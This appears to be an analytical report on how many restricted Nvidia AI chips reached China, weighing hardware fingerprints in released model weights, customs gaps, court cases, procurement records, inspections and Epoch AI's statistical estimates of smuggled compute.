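Still, there are good reasons to think Blackwells did much of the training. Developers normally generate the starting weights as the first step of a training job, on the machines that will run the rest of it. The 24 disclosed models fit this pattern. If developers often created weights on one type of chip and trained them on another, the method should have disagreed with some of the disclosures. A company that wanted to hide its hardware would also have reason to create the weights on a lawful chip and train them on a restricted one, which is the opposite of what DePue found.

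Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted six weeks before K3, has a mixed fingerprint. Most of its weights are older and match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added something to an existing model on newer machines. A Hopper reading is a poor guide to later training, because a developer can continue training an old model on Blackwells without disturbing its original fingerprint.

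DeepSeek's V4 may also have been trained on a mixture of chips. Training could have started on Blackwells and moved later to the Huawei chips that Reuters reported were used. The fingerprint gives no information about any stage of training after the first.

### What a match does for the earlier claims

Readers could not tell whether The Information's story about DeepSeek's smuggled Blackwells and the US official's later allegation came from the same source. DePue's evidence comes from DeepSeek's own files, so it does not depend on either account.

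This evidence supports only part of the reports. The claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells for V4 now rates at least a 2 ("probably true") on NATO's credibility scale, and a 1 ("confirmed") would be defensible for V4-Flash. The timing also fits. V4 came out in April 2026, so if training took about two months, DeepSeek had access to the chips by February at the latest.

The alleged number of chips, smuggling route and location remain unverified, because neither a seed nor a thread count depends on whether the chip is in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia, or on who owns it. Chinese developers can also rent Blackwells abroad, as Antipov points out, and a rented chip has the same fingerprint as a smuggled one.

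The type of Blackwell chip may hint at how DeepSeek got access to it. Smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, the usual format for the B200 and B300, and V4-Flash matches those chips. V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in racks of 72 that are much harder to move. DeepSeek might have bought one kind and rented the other. But smugglers can presumably move large racks in pieces if the price is high enough, so this is weak evidence.

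Tom's Hardware reports that White House official Michael Kratsios claimed Moonshot acquired servers with GB300s and also accessed GB300s in Thailand. K3's 152-core pattern is consistent with both claims, but it is equally consistent with GB200s, which have the same number of cores.

The fingerprint doesn't show how many chips were used either. Unemployment Labs based its published cluster sizes on separate calculations about training runs, so a reader can accept the chip identification and reject the sizes. Those sizes have also been inconsistent. Antipov gives about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, while the report's own table gives 2,000 to 3,000.

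### Why Hopper readings say less

H200s, lawfully bought H800s and restricted H100s all have the same number of cores and leave the same pattern. The method therefore cannot help resolve the oldest dispute about DeepSeek, which is whether it had H100s as well as H800s. Its V3 model matches Hopper, which is consistent with DeepSeek's disclosure, but it would also match if DeepSeek had used smuggled H100s.

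The same goes for the Hopper readings at Alibaba, Tencent and the others. These companies could have used old H800s, smuggled H100s, rented machines abroad or, for the most recent models, H200s under the licences available since January 2026, so a Hopper match does not prove compliance. Blackwell matches are more informative because Nvidia has never been free to sell those chips to China, and Unemployment Labs knows of no reported licence for one. That rules out an ordinary lawful purchase for use in China, though renting remains possible.

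### Repeating the test and evading it

DePue published code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the experiments. On 16 November, four days after publication, Antipov wrote that the findings had not yet all been independently confirmed. Confirming the V4-Flash finding should take little computing. Someone with access to a B300 could enter the recovered seed, generate the rows in standard PyTorch and compare them with the file DeepSeek published. Repeating the search from scratch would take far more computing, but would also show whether another team arrives at the same seed.

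A blind trial would be even more useful. A third party could collect models whose hardware it knows but has not disclosed, preferably including many that used Blackwells, and ask DePue to identify the chips. This would test the method on the chip generation that matters most and show how often it finds nothing.

Trials of this kind are worth doing soon, because the trace is easy to remove. With little effort, a developer can create the starting values on another chip, choose a long random seed or overwrite the rows for unused tokens. The US official quoted by Deccan Herald had expected DeepSeek to remove such signs before releasing its model, but DeepSeek released V4-Flash with hundreds of rows intact, so it either didn't try or didn't know about this one. Developers now know about it, so the absence of a Blackwell fingerprint in a model whose training began after 12 November 2026 will be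 much weaker evidence than before.

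## Following chips through trade records, inspections and court cases

A hardware fingerprint can show that a developer used a Blackwell chip, but not who bought the chip or how it reached the developer. To find that out, investigators use documents such as customs declarations, stock counts, indictments and purchase contracts. Most of the available records concern middlemen in Southeast Asia. These records can show that chips left the lawful supply chain, but they rarely identify a particular Chinese developer.

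### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

The largest known discrepancy concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that installs Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them out. Its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In December 2025, Bloomberg compared the number of chips Megaspeed had imported with the number Nvidia had found at Megaspeed's sites.

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online, a Thai news site. The hardware contained about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. Nvidia staff had catalogued servers and racks on site equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference is about 50,000 chips, which Epoch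 values at about $1.7 billion.

These chips are missing only in the sense that one list is longer than the other. Several explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were in warehouses | Nvidia said it later checked more warehouses and found the hardware | A published list of serial numbers |
| They arrived after Nvidia's visits | Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025 | The dates of the visits |
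| Customs data counted some twice | A server that moves from Malaysia to Indonesia is an import in both | Matching serial numbers across the two countries |
| Megaspeed moved or sold them elsewhere | Malaysia is investigating whether a subsidiary's imports left the country | Export declarations and sales contracts |
| Somebody diverted them to China | Chinese buyers pay high prices for Blackwells | The same serial numbers in a Chinese data centre |

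Nvidia's warehouse explanation is plausible. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposted a summary of Bloomberg's story, reports that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in data centres. But fewer than 68,000 of the imported chips were older models, so at least 18,000 of the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued must have been Blackwells. Both figures can be right if Nvidia's total included chips in storage. However, the stored chips would be worth more than a billion dollars, and a rental business earns nothing from chips it leaves in storage.

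Nvidia's account has also become harder to accept. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from November 2026. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. In December 2025 it announced that it had found the missing hardware in warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were there.

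Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. This shortfall is separate from the earlier 50,000, the difference between imports and chips found on site, but the two may have the same cause. If Nvidia's inspectors worked from a sales list that left out 50,000 chips, they could have found every chip on the list and concluded in good faith that nothing was missing. Nvidia did tell Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be.

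The 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, reached Malaysia five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. The US government had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacements since then, but this many chips would fill about 244 racks, far more than repairs could require. A server manufacturer may have delivered them without Nvidia's approval, or they may have come from an order that predated the ban. In either case, the records are evidence that the ban failed, but they trace the chips only as far as Malaysia and are not evidence that they went to China.

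If Bloomberg's total of 136,000 included this shipment, late arrivals could account for about a third of the gap. About 32,000 chips would remain unexplained.

International Business Times (2026), citing Reuters, later put Megaspeed's contracts for Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the imports that Bloomberg counted. A buyer may cancel a contract or never receive all the goods, so the difference does not show that another $8.7 billion of chips is missing.

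TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) reports that filings place Blackwell servers at a site tied to Megaspeed's founder. The filings are more incriminating than a gap in a stock count because they indicate that restricted hardware is in China. But without serial numbers, they don't show that the servers came from Megaspeed's imports.

Ownership is also disputed. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Both claims could be right, since a person can control a company through others without being listed as a shareholder, but neither shows where any chips are.

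According to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Commerce agents later inspected Megaspeed's locations with help from Singapore's police, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

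Later that month, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Anyone supplying them with goods under US export rules needs a licence and will normally be refused one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. The rule does not state that any diversion took place, so the listing does not prove that the 50,000 chips went to China.

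Megaspeed says it follows US export rules. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could answer most of the questions in the table if it lists serial numbers and starts from complete sales records, but a total alone would settle very little, especially since Megaspeed is paying the firm.

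For now, the gap is good evidence that Nvidia could not publicly account for all of a major customer's chips in late 2025, but much weaker evidence that 50,000 chips reached China.

### When two countries record different trade

Customs offices record most international trade twice, once when goods leave one country and again when they arrive in another. Comparing the two records, known as mirror trade data, can expose goods that someone hid from one of the customs offices. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

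Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. A smuggler in Malaysia has to hide a server's destination from Malaysian officials and American investigators. The Chinese importer has less to hide because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch notes. The same server could therefore be declared falsely when it leaves Malaysia but accurately when it enters China.

The $3.2 billion difference is enough to buy about 91,000 chips at $35,000 each, roughly the mainland price of an H200 in late 2025. This is not an estimate of smuggling, because many servers contain no accelerators and a gap this large can arise without anyone breaking the law.

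Re-exports are probably the most important innocent explanation. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, as far as the exporter knows. If a Singapore dealer buys a server built in Malaysia and sells it to a company in Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Enough sales of this kind could explain the entire gap.

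Lawful trade was large enough for this to matter. Epoch estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. If manufacturers had assembled less than a fifth of that hardware in Malaysia and sold it through third countries, the difference would be just as large.

Differences in valuation explain less of the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but for goods as expensive as servers this should add only a few per cent. Dealers' markups are larger. Epoch finds that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but even doubling $0.6 billion gives only $1.2 billion.

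Timing matters little over such a long period. The two countries record a server that leaves Malaysia in December and reaches China in January in different years, but this affects only the few weeks at each end of the period.

Inconsistent product codes can cause larger errors. Countries share a common system for classifying goods, but shippers and customs officers do not always apply it the same way. A server without its chips, or a tray from a larger rack, might leave Malaysia as computer parts and enter China as a computer. A comparison that covers only complete servers would then include it in China's imports but not in Malaysia's exports.

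Analysts could test these explanations with more trade data. They could check whether Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to explain the gap, and repeat the comparison with servers and computer parts combined. They could also look at 2021, when there were no chip controls to evade. If China's figure was already six times Malaysia's that year, smuggling would be a poor explanation for the later gap.

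Mirror data can also miss smuggling entirely. If a server is falsely described on both the export and import declarations, the server figures show no gap. An American-made server that passes through Malaysia should appear in China's records as an import from the United States, if the importer declares its origin correctly. Restricted servers could therefore have taken that route even if the Malaysian and Chinese figures matched perfectly.

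### How much the Supermicro case establishes

Court documents can be far more specific than trade totals, but readers have to distinguish prosecutors' allegations from admissions and jury findings. The largest chip case so far involves people associated with Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", ordered servers as though for its own use, and that a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Epoch thinks Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies, so the two cases should not be merged.

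Prosecutors valued Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 at $2.5 billion, a figure that news reports usually give as the value of the diverted servers. Prosecutors specified at least $510 million of servers as diverted to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch quotes the indictment as alleging that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, and takes this to mean at least half of the $2.5 billion.

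Epoch estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, the three readings of the case come to very different numbers:

| Reading | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Company-1 bought | $2.5 billion | 80,000 |
| At least half of it | At least $1.25 billion | At least 40,000 |
| The diversion with a specified value | At least $510 million | At least 16,000 |

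An indictment means that a grand jury heard the prosecution's evidence and found enough to justify a trial. The defence has not yet had a chance to challenge that evidence in front of a jury, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the defendant admits to the crime and usually agrees to a statement of facts. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). It is now reasonable to treat the scheme's existence as established. The plea doesn't by itself confirm the $2.5 billion or the $510 million, since a person can be guilty of conspiracy whatever the total was. It also doesn't establish anyone else's guilt, and defendants often plead guilty in the hope of a lighter sentence.

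A plea agreement can support a chip count if it includes one. Epoch counts 1,776 H100s in the separate case of the company Hao Global, citing a plea deal as its basis for believing the chips reached China. That figure is much smaller than any in the Supermicro case, but better supported.

A conviction at trial means a jury found the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt after the defence had challenged the evidence. But the jury in a conspiracy case may not have to decide how many chips arrived, or whether any did. Judges often settle disputed amounts at sentencing, where the standard of proof is lower.

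None of the three men has been convicted by a jury. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial is due in March 2027; the court postponed it because Supermicro's response to a grand jury subpoena might produce documents that help his defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

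Supermicro is not a defendant, and prosecutors allege that the three men deceived its compliance staff. Fortune (2026) reports that, after an internal investigation, the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has also subpoenaed the company. A subpoena demands evidence and does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing.

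The exact charge matters when using court cases to count chips in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes three people who allegedly "sought" millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand. Chips that were sought may never have been delivered, so this case adds nothing to the count unless other evidence shows that they arrived.

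In Singapore, prosecutors charged three people with fraud in February 2025 over servers that had gone to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips but that "we do not know for certain" (Fortune, 2025) whether they had stayed in Malaysia. A fraud conviction might require only that the defendants lied to a supplier about who would use the servers. In November 2026, Singapore charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls these servers "smuggled" in its headline, but its text describes the purchases as questionable and says the servers may contain Nvidia accelerators.

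### Contracts and advertisements inside China

Chinese public institutions publish many of their purchases, so procurement records can show where some chips ended up. C4ADS searched contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. Many were part of large orders that included other equipment, and the sellers were often regional dealers with no apparent authorisation from Nvidia.

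The contracts are good evidence that restricted models were on sale in China. They are weaker evidence of smuggling, because a contract's date doesn't show when the chip entered the country. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* cites four A100s bought by a state telecommunications institute. A dealer could have imported them lawfully before October 2022 and kept them, or bought them second-hand from someone who had.

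Some of the other examples are weaker. In a tender, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards, but it had not yet awarded the contract. A hospital project at Peking University involved restricted networking equipment but no listed Nvidia accelerator. The entry for Minzu University mentions a facial recognition server but no chip model. Readers would need the full list of contracts to judge how many of the 56 chips must have entered China after the rules changed.

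C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low, since it covers about six months and includes only chips that documents mention by name. That seems right, but 56 chips would fill only seven ordinary AI servers. The contracts show that a trade exists but not how large it is. They also don't cover private developers such as DeepSeek, which do not have to publish their purchases this way.

C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than the price of one eight-chip H200 server in mainland China in late 2025. Individual shipment records are better evidence than a gap between national totals because they tie particular goods to a route. Some shipments could still have innocent explanations, such as a repair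 or a return to the seller, and a shipment to Hong Kong may go on to another country. The search would also miss servers that smugglers labeled as something else.

Advertisements suggest a much larger trade, but they are less reliable. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 GPUs and those for individual cards averaged about 400. CNAS calculated that this implied a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but warned that the data were "patchy and likely unreliable".

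Posting a listing costs almost nothing. Several brokers may advertise the same servers, or offer chips they don't have and would try to get only after a customer paid. Some listings may be out of date or fraudulent, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate their size. A few inflated claims would also raise the average across sellers.

Another figure in the CNAS study gives some reason to suspect double counting. A Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. If that was roughly right, and sellers had 100,000 in stock, most of the H100s in China would have been waiting for a buyer. That would be strange when developers were complaining of a shortage. The founder may have guessed too low, but it is at least as likely that many listings referred to the same chips or to chips that did not exist.

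Photographs and completed sales are better evidence. Reporters have seen contracts and pictures of smuggled hardware, and CNAS cites a broker's $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Analysts have used such cases, along with the listings and indictments, in statistical models of the total trade.

### What inspections and location checks can verify

An inspector can look for the chips themselves, but the Supermicro case shows how easily an inspection can fail. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. Some of the replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

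Counting labelled boxes verifies very little. A better inspection would begin with a complete list of serial numbers for the machines sold to the company. The inspector would choose some machines at random, ask to see them, switch them on and read the identity stored in each chip.

This need not take long if many chips are missing. Suppose 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were really gone, leaving 63% in place. The chance of picking ten at random and finding all ten would be:

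0.63¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Random checks are much worse at finding small losses than large ones. If only 1% of the chips were missing, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 90% of the time. The method also requires a complete list of chips. If Nvidia's count of sales omitted 50,000 chips, no sample drawn from it could reveal that they were gone.

What an inspection reveals also depends on its purpose. Epoch quotes a report that the $120 million order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed. An engineer checking cables and cooling may have no reason to ask who the real customer is.

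Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips are that day. In the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks, so a site could pass an inspection and be empty a few weeks later. Inspectors who visit one site at a time may also count the same servers twice if the owner moves them between visits. Unannounced return visits and continuous records of a site's electricity use help, but both need staff. CNAS put the annual enforcement budget of BIS, the export-control office, at about $55 million, well under half of what smugglers probably earned from three reported cases.

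Location checks are meant to solve this problem by making the chip report regularly. CNAS proposed in June 2025 that BIS require foreign owners to prove periodically, through software, that their chips were not in China. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. The chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

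The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that it has a poor connection. A chip that is switched off can't reply. If Megaspeed's missing chips were in warehouse boxes, as Nvidia maintains, only an in-person inspection could have distinguished them from smuggled ones.

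Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia would pass even if a developer in Beijing were renting it, so the method helps to test claims about holdings and smuggling but not about access.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not yet required such checks by law. Lawmakers were still adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Nvidia's tracking requirement for foreign companies that rent out its chips was only days old and did not cover owners who use their chips only for themselves.

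## Estimating a national total from partial evidence

Court cases, customs records and advertisements each cover part of the smuggling trade, but most of it probably leaves no public trace, so any total for China has to include an estimate of the unreported part. The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 model. Its median is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

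Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China. Epoch therefore estimated the smuggled total twice, once from reports of diverted chips and once from reports about resellers, and combined the results.

### Scaling up the known cases

The diversion side starts with twelve allegations from 2024 and 2025. The smallest involves a college student with six chips, and the largest is the Supermicro case. Together they come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. That sum could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It could also be far too low, because investigators and reporters probably miss most smuggling. The calculation corrects for both problems:

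total = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch's central assumption is that 80% of what has been reported is accurate. If the allegations are rounded up to 300,000 H100e, 240,000 survive this discount, and the total then depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Calculation | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 240,000 ÷ 0.80 | 300,000 |
| 25% | 240,000 ÷ 0.25 | 960,000 |
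| 10% | 240,000 ÷ 0.10 | 2,400,000 |

Overestimating the detection rate can distort the total more than underestimating it. Changing the rate from 25% to 80% lowers the total by 660,000 H100e, but changing it from 25% to 10% raises the total by more than 1.4 million. Estimates of this kind therefore have a long tail of high values.

Epoch's median estimate of diverted chips is about 530,000 H100e, well below 960,000, mainly because Epoch also discounts the two largest cases individually. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. Using the midpoints of both ranges leaves about 190,000 H100e of alleged diversion. Multiplying by 80% accuracy gives about 150,000, and dividing that by a 25% detection rate gives roughly 610,000. The remaining gap between 610,000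 and 530,000 presumably comes from the shapes of the probability distributions Epoch used.

Epoch's main text gives the detection rate a 90% interval of 10–80% and a median of 25%, while a note gives 10–60% and 24.5%. The model probably uses the note's version. If Epoch used the same kind of skewed range here as it did for the number of sellers, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends. That is 24.5% for 10–60%, matching the note, and 28% for 10–80%. The discrepancy matters little for the median but more for the low end of the estimate. In the simplified example, a detection rate of 60% gives 400,000 H100e, while 80% gives 300,000.

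### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch drew on estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. Catching a repeat offender can also expose years of earlier shipments, whereas a drug seizure may reveal only that shipment.

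This is a reasonable starting point, but tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion their ordinary work misses, while nobody can inspect a random sample of Chinese data centres. Enforcement is also thin. CNAS wrote in 2025 that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That suggests a rate below 25%, though journalists have found several of the cases on Epoch's list without that officer's help.

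A detection rate that counts fraud cases may also differ from one that counts chips. Suppose there are ten smuggling schemes, one with 80,000 chips and nine with 1,000 each. Investigators who find only the largest have detected 10% of the schemes but about 90% of the chips. Large schemes need more suppliers, paperwork and warehouse space, so they are probably easier to find.

This matters because Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch's list. Dividing their chips by 25% assumes that for every scheme of this size that has come to light, there is roughly three times as much smuggling that has not. It also magnifies any mistake about either case:

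| Allegations counted | Alleged H100e | Total at 80% accuracy and 25% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 282,000 | 900,000 |
| All except Megaspeed | 171,000 | 550,000 |
| Half of Supermicro, no Megaspeed | 100,000 | 320,000 |

If Megaspeed's chips were in warehouses, as Nvidia maintains, the simplified estimate would fall by about 350,000 H100e, more than all twelve allegations combined.

Using different detection rates for large and small schemes would make more sense. With 60% for the two largest schemes and 10% for the rest, the simplified total is about 580,000. This is close to Epoch's median estimate for diversion, so the uniform rate didn't necessarily give a bad estimate. However, the 60% and 10% rates are also guesses.

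A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate of past smuggling rise whenever a new case surfaces, even though the amount smuggled can no longer change. Suppose prosecutors reveal a new case next month, involving 20,000 H100e smuggled in 2025. At 80% accuracy and 25% detection, the estimate would rise by 64,000 H100e, but the new case might only mean that investigators are catching up. Epoch acknowledges that unpublished investigations may exist, and more cases have surfaced since April 2026. Anyone who adds new allegations to the model should also raise the detection rate.

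### Counting the sellers

The resale-based estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, so it does not need a detection rate. Epoch took most of its 2024 inputs from the CNAS report of June 2025.

CNAS started from a Wall Street Journal report of more than 70 distributors in China, and its own searches found a similar number. It allowed for the true figure being about half or double that, giving a 90% interval of 38 to 150. Some vendors have several online shops or nothing to sell, while others never advertise. For sales, it used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The middle values, calculated in the same way as for the detection rate, are about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips:

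75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips a year

Epoch also estimated that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 82% raises the total to about 143,000.

The volume per vendor is the weakest input. According to CNAS, news reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of CNAS's range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips. Most of the estimate therefore comes from CNAS's judgment that a few big sellers handle far more than the reports show. Some evidence supports this judgment. Reporters found single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which together would make up more than half of a 15,000-chip market, and that seems unlikely.

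Double counting could instead make the estimate too high. If a wholesaler sells a server to a broker who resells it to a developer, both vendors' sales include the same chips. If every chip passed through two vendors on average, the true total would be half the calculated one. Reporters also made direct contact with only 25 of the 70 distributors. If the others had no chips, the number of vendors would be below even the low end of the range.

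For 2025, Epoch widened its range for the number of vendors to 20 to 200, because fewer reports had counted them. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through a single reseller, Gate of the Era. At the average price in Epoch's data, that reseller's sales come to about 9,600 chips in a quarter, or nearly 40,000 a year at that rate.

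Some of those chips may be the ones prosecutors described in the Supermicro case, since the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers. This overlap wouldn't inflate Epoch's total, because Epoch averages the two sides instead of adding them, but it would make the two sides less independent than they look.

### Combining thousands of guesses

Multiplying the middle value of each input gives a single estimate but doesn't show how wrong it might be. Monte Carlo simulation estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. A computer might draw an accuracy of 72% and a detection rate of 31% on one pass, then 88% and 14% on the next. ChinaTalk did this 200,000 times for its own estimate. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval is the range that remains after removing the lowest and highest 5% of results.

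Researchers choose the ranges, and the simulation only calculates what those choices imply together. Running it many times adds no evidence about smuggling. A 90% interval is therefore trustworthy only if the ranges are sensible and the formula leaves out nothing important. CNAS tried to allow for such errors by assigning a 5% chance that its whole framework was wrong.

The width of the interval also depends on which inputs vary together. If each pass uses one average sales figure for all vendors, they are all large in some passes and all small in others, so the totals vary enormously. If each vendor's sales are drawn separately, the large and small vendors mostly cancel out and the interval becomes very narrow. Epoch considered both extremes unrealistic, so it gave vendors' sales both a shared component and individual variation.

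Epoch's simulations produced a median of about 530,000 H100e for diversion (90% interval: 180,000 to 1.6 million) and about 700,000 for resale (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch then averaged draws from the two, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is above the 615,000 midpoint despite the extra weight on diversion, because averaging two skewed distributions raises the median.

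A small example shows why. Suppose each side has three equally likely results: 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million. The median of each is 500,000. Averaging every possible pair with equal weights gives nine equally likely results:

| | Resale: 250,000 | Resale: 500,000 | Resale: 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diversion: 250,000** | 250,000 | 375,000 | 625,000 |
| **Diversion: 500,000** | 375,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
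| **Diversion: 1,000,000** | 625,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |

The middle of the nine results is 625,000. When one side is high and the other low, the high value pulls the average up by more than the low value pulls it down. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer, since the average has a one-in-nine chance of being 250,000, compared with one in three for each side.

This narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated, but they are partly related because both sides rely on some of the same reporting. If Epoch had instead drawn each result from one side or the other at random, the median would still have been between 530,000 and 700,000, but the interval would have stayed much wider.

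Epoch's conclusion that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 H100e depends partly on whether one uses the combined results or the diversion estimate alone. In the combined results, a little over 5% of simulations fall below that number. In the diversion estimate alone, about a fifth would, if the results have the usual skewed shape, so "very likely" would be a safer description.

### How much the estimates support one another

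CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch all estimated totals in the hundreds of thousands. The table gives their median estimates, using Epoch's conversion of CNAS's chip count into H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100e | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
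| Through 2025, H100e | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates are closer in chip counts than in H100 equivalents (H100e) because Epoch assumed a larger share of Blackwells than ChinaTalk did, about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

Epoch dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, which must be a mistake for 2026, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS median, published in June 2025, and discussed the Supermicro charges of March 2026. The year matters because ChinaTalk was looking back at 2025 with much of the same evidence as Epoch, which is less impressive than making a forecast in early 2025 that later evidence supported.

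ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 adds 312,000 for 2025 to the CNAS median of 140,000 for 2024. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e, but Epoch's reading is that about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, which are about a third as powerful as H100s. Correcting this would lower the total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk calculated its 90% interval, 193,500 to 1,345,000, by adding the low ends for the two years and adding the high ends. That interval is too wide unless smuggling was unusually low in both years or unusually high in both.

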